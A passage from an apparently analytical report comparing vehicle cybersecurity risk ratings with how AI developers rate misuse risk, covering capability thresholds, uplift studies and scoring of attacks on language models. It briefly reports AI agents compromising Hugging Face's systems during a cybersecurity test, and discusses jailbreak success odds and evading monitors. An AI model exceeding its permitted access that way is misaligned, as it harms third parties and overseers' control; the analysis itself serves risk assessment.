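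Authorities have also met to discuss difficult cases. Japan and the UNECE secretariat organized ten workshops to support uniform application, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of papers on vehicle regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* summarizes a separate workshop in 2022, where participants concluded that R155 had mainly had its effect through its risk assessment requirements. They warned that turning the list of threats into a checklist could make those requirements less effective.

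One remaining dispute is whether the authority that approves a vehicle can rely on a management-system certificate from another country. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records an official clarification that it can. But in May 2026, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that authorities refuse approval unless they issued the certificate themselves. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026) summarizes the aim as letting one authority assess the company and the vehicle together.

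The proposal would help a reviewer compare a vehicle's ratings with the process that produced them. At present, one authority may know the process well while another sees only the results. But a management system covers a whole company, and some carmakers use several authorities. Comments listed in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) call the consequences for these carmakers huge and suggest that authorities could exchange information instead.

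### What exida's assessors accepted

Before a carmaker applies for approval, it or its suppliers may hire a company to assess their work against ISO/SAE 21434. Röttgermann and colleagues do these assessments for exida. They often met companies that rated attacks with HEAVENS and claimed the results were equivalent to attack-potential ratings. They tested that claim for HEAVENS in general, without examining any one company's ratings.

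The assessors compared the HEAVENS and attack-potential ratings for all 256 combinations of the four factors that both methods use. In the original HEAVENS scoring, each factor gets 0 to 3 points, with more points for a harder attack. Attack potential also requires a score for elapsed time, which the assessors set to half the sum of the other four attack-potential scores. They also merged the two highest of HEAVENS's five threat levels to match the standard's four feasibility levels.

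They report that the two methods gave the same rating for 189 combinations, while HEAVENS rated 55 one level higher and 12 one level lower. They concluded that using HEAVENS with their formula seems appropriate for rating feasibility, since only the 12 lower ratings could cause a company to miss a risk it should reduce.

However, these counts do not follow from the formula they published. Suppose an attack requires strictly confidential knowledge (11 points) and a difficult window of opportunity (10), but no special skill or equipment. The formula adds 10.5 points for time, bringing the total to 31.5, which means very low feasibility. HEAVENS gives the same attack 3 + 3 = 6 points, which means medium feasibility, two levels higher.

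Across all 256 combinations, the published formula and tables give matching ratings in fewer than 100 cases, and HEAVENS gives the higher rating in nearly all the others. Leaving elapsed time out of the total brings the number of matches close to the published figure, which may explain the discrepancy. But HEAVENS then gives the lower rating in 41 cases instead of 12. Either way, the evidence that the methods are comparable is weaker than the assessors reported.

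Using the formula also means assuming that a long attack is difficult in some other way, because the formula leaves out time. Suppose an attack would take a layman four years, with public information, household tools and unlimited access. On the attack-potential scale, it scores 19 for time and 0 for everything else, which means medium feasibility. Under the formula, it scores 0, which means high feasibility. Röttgermann and colleagues see this omission as an advantage because they consider time secondary, although time carries the most points in the standard's scale.

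Their acceptance covered only rating the feasibility of attacks on components. For a whole vehicle, they do not think a company can claim to follow the standard just by using HEAVENS, which weights the types of damage differently and counts the company's financial losses instead of the road user's. They also reject the argument that, because the standard only recommends its three examples, a company can use any method it likes. The company has to explain why its method gives adequate results.

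### Flexibility and convenient ratings

FDA and the vehicle authorities leave similar choices to manufacturers, but they have different ways of checking the results.

| | FDA | Authorities under R155 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | The manufacturer chooses and explains it | The carmaker chooses and explains it |
| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer's criteria | The carmaker's stated tolerance |
| Evidence from tests | Reviewers read the manufacturer's results | Reviewers read the carmaker's results and test a sample |
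| Consistency between reviewers | One agency reviews all devices | Authorities exchange methods and approvals |
| Checks after sale | Inspections and warning letters | Annual reports and possible withdrawal of approval |

This flexibility is useful because a scale that suits an insulin pump may not suit an unconnected thermometer, and a fixed list of protections could discourage carmakers from adopting better ones. A manufacturer that has to justify a rating may also learn more about its product than one that only fills in a form. The 2022 workshop's warning about checklists reflects this concern.

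But a reviewer who mainly checks reasoning and consistency can miss ratings that are consistently too low. If a carmaker underestimates every attacker's skill by the same amount, its ratings will still be consistent with each other and with its written method. The Abbott case suggests that reviewers do better when they can compare the ratings with an independent assessment. However, a rule that relies on such assessments could discourage companies from commissioning them, unless regulators require them or give credit for them.

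Ratings may soon have more influence on what authorities examine. Under another proposal from May 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, equipment with negligible cybersecurity risk of its own would need no further assessment when a manufacturer installs it in a vehicle, if it connects only through an approved interface and the manufacturer lists it in the application. This would save work on harmless equipment, but it would also give manufacturers more reason to seek a "negligible" rating.

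Technical services could counter this by testing some low-rated risks at random, which R155 already allows. Suppose a carmaker rates 40 risks as low, four of them wrongly, and testing any of those four would reveal the mistake. Testing five of the 40 at random would give a 43% chance of finding at least one mistake. Because the carmaker would not know in advance which five the service would choose, it would have a reason to check all 40.

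## How the likelihood of AI misuse is estimated today

AI developers also assess their own models before release. A model that finds flaws in software could help a hospital secure its infusion pumps or help a gang disable them. The developer can estimate how often people will use the model to cause harm, or judge how much easier the model makes an attack. The EU asks developers to estimate the probability of harm, but they base most of their decisions on what a model can do.

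### What the EU and the US ask for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to meet them. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its chairs call the Code a voluntary tool, so providers can comply with the law by other means.

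According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, providers that follow the Code estimate the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. They start from scenarios of how harm could occur, model how each might unfold after release, and consider test results and later monitoring. They then compare the estimates with risk tiers, which they must define in advance and be able to measure.

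Providers can express the probability in words, such as "unlikely", or place it in a risk matrix instead of giving a number. They define the tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates. A provider could therefore follow the Code with a capability threshold and a probability estimate in words.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in 2025. NIST describes it as voluntary best practices for identifying, measuring and mitigating risks. NIST's general framework for AI, from 2023, defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The 2025 draft adds an appendix on model evaluations, which test what a model can do. An evaluation can show that a model is able to write attack code, but not how many people will ask it to, so a developer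 needs other evidence to estimate the probability of misuse.

### Where likelihood enters the developers' thresholds

Capability thresholds are the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The developer commits to adding safeguards if a model reaches a threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat.

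Neither level includes a probability, but OpenAI set the High level for biology at the point where it expects attacks by non-state groups to become significantly more likely and frequent. Once a model reaches a level, OpenAI also assesses how likely severe harm is with safeguards in place. It then decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without setting a maximum probability.

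OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU Code and a Californian law, states that the company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Yet its upper two tiers for cyberattacks and for biological weapons largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, even though it covers much smaller harms, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from a maximum acceptable risk, the smaller harms would probably have lower thresholds.

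Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to likelihood in relative terms. One of its thresholds covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". A developer can make this argument without knowing how likely such harm already was.

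Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report analyzes the absolute risk that remains after Anthropic's safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic does not specify how to express that risk, and it acknowledges that developers' ideas of a good risk assessment may differ greatly. Carmakers face the same problem when their suppliers choose their own rating methods.

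In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the threshold for cyberattacks, called a Critical Capability Level, if its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so this definition includes likelihood, even though the company tests for capability.

All these comparisons need a baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in biology with the help they could get from the tools available in 2021. For help with entirely new weapons, Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline. The fixed date matters because small increases compound. If each of eight successive models made an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look alarming, but the chance of success would have more than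 doubled (1.1⁸ = 2.14).

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

### One threshold, from test result to release

In 2026, OpenAI applied its Critical threshold for cybersecurity for the first time, to a model called Astra. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a goal.

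OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the main results. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last test in the table.

| Test | Astra's result | Limits of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser component | Full score | Astra may have learned about the flaws in training |
| Attacking a well-protected browser | A working attack after 29 hours, adapted to the official release in 12 more | The first version attacked lacked some protections |
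| Attacking a well-protected operating system | Full control within 12 hours | The attack started from an ordinary account on the machine |
| 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 86 solved, compared with 34 for the previous model | No success against fully hardened targets |

The browser and operating system results support a Critical rating, but Irregular's finding leaves room for doubt because much depends on what counts as "hardened" and how many systems are "many". OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a less cautious company could have used the same results to argue that Astra was still below the threshold.

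The decisions took about four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Its framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level. In practice, some training continued under the new controls, while the largest planned run stayed on hold.

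The threshold was only part of the reason for OpenAI's delay. Its agents had also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and a two-week pause in some training.

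OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The company had restarted the large training run four days earlier. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first.

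A refusal rate does not measure the probability of an attack. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. But the test prompts were deliberately difficult, and an attacker would also have to get past automated monitors and avoid losing the account. To estimate the probability of severe harm, OpenAI would need to know how many people will try to cause it, how often they will evade every safeguard, and how often they will then succeed.

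OpenAI made the decision without publishing any of these figures. OpenAI says it considered three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. For each, it asked whether Astra reduced the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needed. Its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, reviewed a report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then approved the release, which took place on 3 September.

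The biology tests show more clearly how OpenAI turns scores into a rating, because OpenAI compares the scores with thresholds based on experts' performance. Astra scored 56% on virology questions, where the threshold is 31%, roughly the score that the top fifth of experts reach. It passed three of the four tests for the High level, but one of them only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct, which raised its score from 63% to 90%, above the threshold of 80%. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution. Comparing scores with these thresholds shows whether a model can match experts at certain tasks, but it doesn't show how much more likely an attack becomes.

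### Using uncertain risk estimates to set thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should justify their capability thresholds with a *risk threshold*, which sets how likely and how severe a harm can be before it becomes unacceptable. They consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for release decisions, and capabilities easier to evaluate. They therefore recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds to decide releases.

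Suppose, using invented figures, that a government will accept at most 0.01 additional catastrophic attacks a year because of a new model. Twenty groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 0.01% chance of success with existing tools. The table shows how many successful attacks a year each of two models would add, one that raises the chance to 0.02% and one that raises it to 0.1%.

| Groups that attempt an attack each year | Added attacks per year, weaker model | Added attacks per year, stronger model |
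|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

With 20 groups, only the stronger model exceeds the limit, so the developer would place its capability threshold between the two models. If there were actually 200 groups, both models would exceed the limit, and if there were only two, neither would. A tenfold error in the number of groups therefore puts the threshold in the wrong place, and no later test of a model's capabilities would reveal the mistake.

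The proposal gives the developer a better chance to examine the risk estimate, though it does not make the estimate more accurate. The developer can publish its assumptions and consult outside experts months before a release, when less money depends on the answer. It can also see which assumptions matter most, such as the number of groups in this example.

Developers have adopted capability thresholds much more readily than risk thresholds. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a maximum probability of harm that it used to set its thresholds. The EU Code requires providers to estimate probability but lets each one decide what level of risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues expected risk estimates to play a more direct role if they became more reliable.

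*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends starting with a limited number of scenarios and making risk thresholds specific enough that different evaluators would reach the same conclusion about a model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology probably doesn't meet that standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it is unclear whether a model has to enable one in 10,000 novices to create a weapon or all of them.

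### Models that estimate the harm

Other researchers have tried to turn test results into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) uses security puzzles rated for difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve them. Experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully if it had a model that could solve a given puzzle. The researchers then fitted a curve to these estimates, giving less weight to points where the experts disagreed more.

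The curve suggested that AI models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might increase the likelihood of success by 5–10%. The researchers invited 20 experts, but only seven answered every question, and some interpreted the question differently from others. Their answers therefore varied because of confusion about the question as well as uncertainty about AI.

That study covers only the chance that an attack succeeds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also estimates how AI changes the number of attacks and the harm they cause. Its method has four steps:

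1. The researchers choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and harm, and break the attacks down into stages.
2. They estimate the risk in each scenario without AI.
3. Human experts and language models estimate how each part of the risk changes as AI models score higher on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.
4. A Bayesian network, which represents how the parts depend on one another, combines the estimates. The researchers repeatedly draw values from it to get a range of possible outcomes instead of a single figure.

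The next table shows the basic calculation for one scenario, with invented figures.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 110 | × 1.10 |
| Attempts per group each year | 5 | 6 | × 1.20 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 4% | 5% | × 1.25 |
| Loss per success | $2 million | $2 million | × 1.00 |
| Expected loss per year | $40 million | $66 million | × 1.65 |

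A developer that considered only the chance of success would see a 25% increase, but expected losses rise by 65% because more groups attack and each attacks more often. An exploitability rating also leaves out the number of groups and how often they attack.

Breaking an attack into stages also helps developers decide which abilities to test. The 4% chance of success might come from three stages with chances of 80%, 50% and 10%. A model that made the first stage certain would raise the overall chance to only 5%, while one that made the last stage certain would raise it to 40%. A developer would therefore learn more from testing models on the last stage, even if models improved faster at the first.

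The uncertainty grows when the estimates are multiplied. Suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the four figures with AI is within a factor of three of the true value. If their errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the expected loss runs from about $7 million to $594 million. If all four figures were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the expected loss would be about $0.8 million or $5.3 billion, depending on the direction.

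The proportional increase in expected loss can be more certain than the total. If the researchers counted three times as many criminal groups as there really are, both with and without AI, the expected loss would be three times too high, but the increase would still be 65%. This supports Anthropic's approach of asking whether harm becomes "significantly more likely". However, a 65% increase in a tiny risk may matter less than a 5% increase in a large one, so a developer deciding what to fix first still needs some idea of the total.

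Using language models as estimators makes it cheaper to update the figures when a new AI model appears. However, Jafarikhah and colleagues found that language models tend to share the same errors, so they do not provide many independent opinions.

### What each side objects to

These models are also open to the usual objection to attack probabilities, that nobody can predict what attackers will do. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a model that covers every risk scenario would be extremely difficult to build. The total therefore leaves out attacks that the researchers did not think of, which readers can easily forget when the figure is precise.

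The tests also become outdated. OpenAI stopped using its own hacking puzzles to assess Astra because they had become too easy to reveal differences between new models. Similarly, a curve based on such puzzles gives the same estimate for any two models that can solve the hardest one, even if only one of them can also break into a well-protected browser. The researchers would then have to find harder tests and ask the experts again.

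Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that developers already judge probability. When OpenAI decides that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, it has judged that severe harm is unlikely enough. Outsiders cannot see what it assumed or check whether it used the same standard for the previous model. A written estimate, even a very uncertain one, would let outsiders challenge individual assumptions.

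Capability thresholds also give little information about how models with the same rating differ. A model that barely reaches the High level and one that nearly reaches the Critical level are both rated High, although the second could do much more damage. The threshold for High cybersecurity capability partly accounts for the number of attacks, because a model can reach it by removing obstacles to attacking on a larger scale. But the rating does not show whether there would be twice as many attacks or a hundred times as many.

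Criminals attack companies often enough that researchers can compare a forecast with the next year's attacks and correct it, as the developers of EPSS do for software vulnerabilities. Researchers might not be able to check a forecast of AI-assisted biological attacks this way for many years, because a year with no attack would be consistent with both a 0.1% and a 5% annual risk. AI developers therefore have a better basis for using numerical estimates in decisions about common cybercrime than about biological weapons.

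## Rating an AI capability by the attack effort it removes

An AI developer that cannot predict how many people will misuse a model can still estimate how much work the model would save them. Carmakers already break the work of an attack into the five factors of attack potential. The same factors can describe uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have.

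### How AI could reduce each kind of effort

| Factor | What AI could do | What a test could compare |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Find a flaw or write attack code faster | Time taken on the same task with and without AI |
| Expertise | Let a less skilled person do an expert's work | Novices with AI, novices without it, and experts without it |
| Knowledge of the item | Work out restricted information from public files or recorded data | Whether people can manage without the confidential documents |
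| Window of opportunity | Shorten the access an attacker needs, or find a remote route | Minutes of access needed with and without AI |
| Equipment | Replace a costly tool with software | Whether the task still works with cheaper equipment |

Time and expertise are the easiest to measure, because researchers can give two groups the same task and let only one use AI. Knowledge is harder to measure, since the tester has to know the secret to judge whether someone has recovered it. Access and equipment depend mostly on physical circumstances. For example, a model may help a thief program a radio, but the thief still has to buy the radio and get near the car.

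### What controlled studies have found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, without human guidance, on tasks that model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. Both could use the internet, and one could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off.

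Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut completion by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The trial also held two of the five factors constant, because everyone had a fully equipped laboratory for the same eight weeks.

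Novices gained far more in a study that used only computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and exercises. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On four of the sets, scores were also available for experts working without AI. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of these, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so a more skilled user might have gained more.

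A developer relying on the computer study might lower the required expertise from expert to layman, which removes 6 points from the attack-potential score, while one relying on completion rates in the laboratory trial would remove none. The laboratory trial is the better guide for an attack that requires laboratory work, though both studies used models from 2025 and later models may help more.

Amazon researchers and outside specialists tested uplift, meaning how much AI helps people plan attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that researchers should define the novice, the baseline and the test for uplift before seeing any results. In their study, one group planned with AI from the start, another planned without it, and a third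 planned without it and then revised the plan with AI. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

The study confirmed a material increase only for radiological plans, even though plans in other fields written with AI sometimes contained expert-level instructions. Good instructions from a model add little if people can write equally good ones from public sources. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the scores depend on the experts' judgment of what would have worked.

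Evidence on hacking by novices is more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (2026) measured time and attempts, as an attack-potential rating would require, but it followed mainly one person, a researcher with no hacking experience who solved four of five puzzles with an AI tool. One person's success cannot show how much was due to the tool and how much to the person's ability.

### A vehicle attack with and without AI

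In this invented example, an attacker wants to control a car's telematics unit, the computer that connects the car to the mobile network. Without AI, the work takes an expert up to six months and requires restricted documents, easy access to the unit and standard equipment. The next table uses the values from ISO/SAE 21434 to show what happens if AI cuts the time to under a month, lets a proficient attacker replace the expert, or does both.

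| What AI reduces | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Expertise | 17 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 24 | Low |
| Time | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 14 | Medium |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |

If the attack could kill, its risk value in the standard's example matrix would rise from 2 to 5. As with attack D, saving time matters more than saving expertise, because the points for time rise sharply after one month.

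Because of the jump, the result depends on where the savings fall on the scale. A tool that cut the work from 26 weeks to five would save 21 weeks but remove no points. A later tool that cut it from five weeks to four would remove 13 points. A developer comparing the tools by their effect on the rating would conclude that only the second one mattered.

The scale also doesn't reflect further reductions in effort once feasibility is high, which covers every total from 0 to 13. Suppose a later model let a layman complete the attack in a day and worked out the restricted information from the unit's own software. The total would fall from 11 to 1, but the rating would stay the same. The difference between a skilled attacker who needs weeks and an amateur who needs a day may be the most important one for an AI developer to detect.

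A simulated attack shows that software can also replace confidential knowledge, even without a language model. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434*, ud din and Ahmed (2026) simulated two ways to falsify a car's reported position in its lane. One attacker had the confidential design data, while the other recorded the car's network traffic and fitted a statistical model to it. Both pushed the car about 1.25 meters off course, and 0.9 meters was enough to leave the lane.

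The attacker with design data scored 21 points, or low feasibility, and the one with recorded traffic scored 8, or high feasibility. Of the 13-point difference, 7 points came from knowledge, 3 from time and 3 from expertise. However, both scores apply only to an attacker who can already read and alter messages on the car's network. The simulated car also weighed only 380 kilograms and traveled at 20 kilometers an hour.

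The study also found that the five factors leave out how well the car's monitors detect an attack. The monitors raised an alarm at most 2.4% of the time during the attack based on recorded traffic. Four cruder attacks got the same high feasibility and the same risk value of 5, although the best monitor caught each of them between 66% and 100% of the time. To account for detection, ud din and Ahmed propose reducing the risk value according to how much of an attack the monitors detect, which gives the attack based on recorded traffic a value of 4.91 and the other four values between 1.00 and 2.35. An AI system that helps attackers hide could therefore matter a great deal without changing an attack-potential score.

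### Google DeepMind's search for costly steps

Google DeepMind measures an attacker's effort as cost, which avoids the jumps in the point scale. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that some stages of a cyberattack have been so expensive that only well-funded groups could complete them. The main danger they see is that AI will make those stages cheap. Their method has four steps:

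1. They choose a "basket" of common attacks, much as statisticians choose a basket of goods to measure inflation. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident records, and chose seven types, including phishing and malware.
2. For each type, they look for bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most.
3. They test how well a model performs the work at those stages. They suggest measuring time, success rate, the skill the user still needs, and whether the model can repeat the attack on other targets.
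4. They aim to combine the results into a score for how far the model lowers the cost of attacks.

To check the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the cost of repeating 13 major attacks since 2010, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts assumed that a Google security specialist of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000 a year, and counted any stage that made up at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck.

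| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the attack tools) | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation (using a vulnerability) | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control (directing the tools remotely) | 6% | 3 |
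| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 3% | 2 |

By these averages, a model that eliminated the effort of weaponization would save an attacker 36% of the total effort. Reducing the effort of both weaponization and reconnaissance by 90% would save only about half, because the other five stages would take as much effort as before. To cut the total effort tenfold, AI would have to help with nearly every stage.

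But the survey assumes an attacker who already has a professional's skills. If a gang can do everything except build the tools, help with weaponization could let it complete an attack it otherwise couldn't carry out. An average saving of 36% would greatly understate that change. A cost estimate, like a feasibility rating, therefore needs a stated attacker.

Rating by cost does work better for the telematics example. At a salary of $500,000, cutting the work from 26 weeks to five saves about $202,000, and cutting it from five weeks to four saves about $10,000. The attack-potential scale gives the first saving 0 points and the second 13.

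The framework's first test results are now out of date. In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including one of the 12 hardest, and Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. By August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The results were also mostly success rates and did not estimate how much money the model would save an attacker. Google DeepMind still uses the method. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes working with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact attacks, and how far foreseeable advances in AI could reduce it.

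### Problems in applying vehicle ratings to AI models

A carmaker rates particular attack paths, but a general-purpose model could help with thousands of them. The usual rule of taking the highest rating would not work, because some attacks, such as simple phishing, are already easy, and the highest rating would be "high" with or without the model. The model's developer would have to choose a set of attacks and compare each one's rating with and without AI.

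It would also need a rule for combining the stages of a single attack. *Graph of Effort* (Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß, 2025) scores the effort of using AI at each of four stages. A score of 0 means a ready-made AI tool exists, and 3 means the attacker would have to train a model without suitable data or a quick way to generate any. The overall score is the lowest of the four.

Suppose AI can easily find targets but offers no practical help with the other three stages. The overall score would be 0, the rating for the greatest exposure to AI, although the attacker still has to do most of the work. Analysts using Google DeepMind's method would look at the stage that takes the most effort and might find no change. That stage is a better guide to uplift because an attacker has to get through all four. Mehra and colleagues let analysts use a weighted average instead, and acknowledge that their design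 needs testing.

Lower skill requirements also increase the number of possible attackers. Suppose 1,000 people have the expertise for an attack, 50,000 are at least proficient, and one in 10,000 of each group wants to carry it out. If AI lets proficient people succeed, the expected number of willing and able attackers rises from 0.1 to 5. The expertise score falls by 3 points, but it would fall by the same amount if only 2,000 people were proficient. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their results that the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt biological misuse is growing. Attack potential doesn't account for the size of that pool or how often its members attack.

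The point values are another obstacle, because they are not based on the difficulty of biological work. In the laboratory trial, hardly anyone finished within eight weeks, so an attack of similar difficulty would score at least 17 points for time with or without AI. Finishing one task six days sooner would not change the total. A developer could create new values for biology, but it would have few real attacks to check them against.

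AI can also help defenders more than a lockpick or a glitching tool can. A model that finds a flaw in the telematics unit could help the carmaker fix it before anyone attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, writes in its report on cyber thresholds, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), that companies must also weigh the benefits to defenders. A rating of the attacker's effort doesn't measure those benefits.

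Finally, a model's rating depends on safeguards that can weaken. Users may find ways around them, the developer may relax them, or an equally capable model may appear without them. Vehicle ratings have a similar problem when someone publishes an attack on a chip, but a chip's resistance does not depend on the company's policy on who may use it.

### Scores for attacks on AI models

Researchers have also used security scores to rate how easily someone could manipulate an AI model. These scores don't measure how much the model would help with some other attack, but how well they have worked still helps in judging whether scales designed for ordinary software transfer to AI.

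In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) rated 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other schemes. They collected eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, poisoned training data and attempts to copy a model. The scores varied little, so a company could not use them to decide which attacks to deal with first.

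Part of that similarity may come from averaging, which tends to pull ratings together. Three language models rated every attack, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the answers and reviewed the reasoning. They had checked the method on nine known software flaws, and the models matched all the official CVSS factors for seven of them. But the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official scores during training.

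A later review, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), supports the finding, at least for jailbreaks. It reports that most forms of jailbreak got the same severity because they had the same ratings for impact and ease. The review also compared CVSS with a risk rating from OWASP, a community that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's scheme usually gave the higher rating and labeled six threats critical, while CVSS labeled none critical. As with vehicles, the choice of method could decide whether anyone acts on a threat.

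Adding up the attacker's effort has not worked well either. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) tampered with half the training images of a neural network that recognizes road signs, which cut its accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps, about 17 minutes of computing, 9% of a processor's capacity and roughly 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no consistent way to combine steps, seconds and hardware, so they report them separately, which leaves the reader to decide whether an attack with fewer steps and more computing is easier.

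Newer schemes keep CVSS but change the method around it. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break* (2026) breaks an attack on an AI system into steps and matches them with published software flaws. It uses the CVSS formula only to rate how easily the attacker can progress, and rates severity separately. Separating the two avoids the double counting that FDA's longer list of factors allows, but a step that doesn't closely match any published flaw would still require judgment.

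OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email or databases. Analysts start with a CVSS score and rate ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, its memory and the tools it can use. An early version, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score with the feature ratings, which could lower a serious flaw's score. *Beyond the Mandate* applied that version to a payment system, and a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 scored only 6.3 in one setting.

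Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). In this version, the CVSS score became a floor to which analysts add points for the agent's features. OWASP warns that the scores still only rank risks, as vehicle risk values do. It also argues that agents require a shift from exploitability to probability, because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. That probability is easier to estimate than the one FDA gave up on, because a tester can repeat an attack on an agent 1,000 times and count the successes, though this doesn't show how many people will try the attack.

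### Practices that carry over

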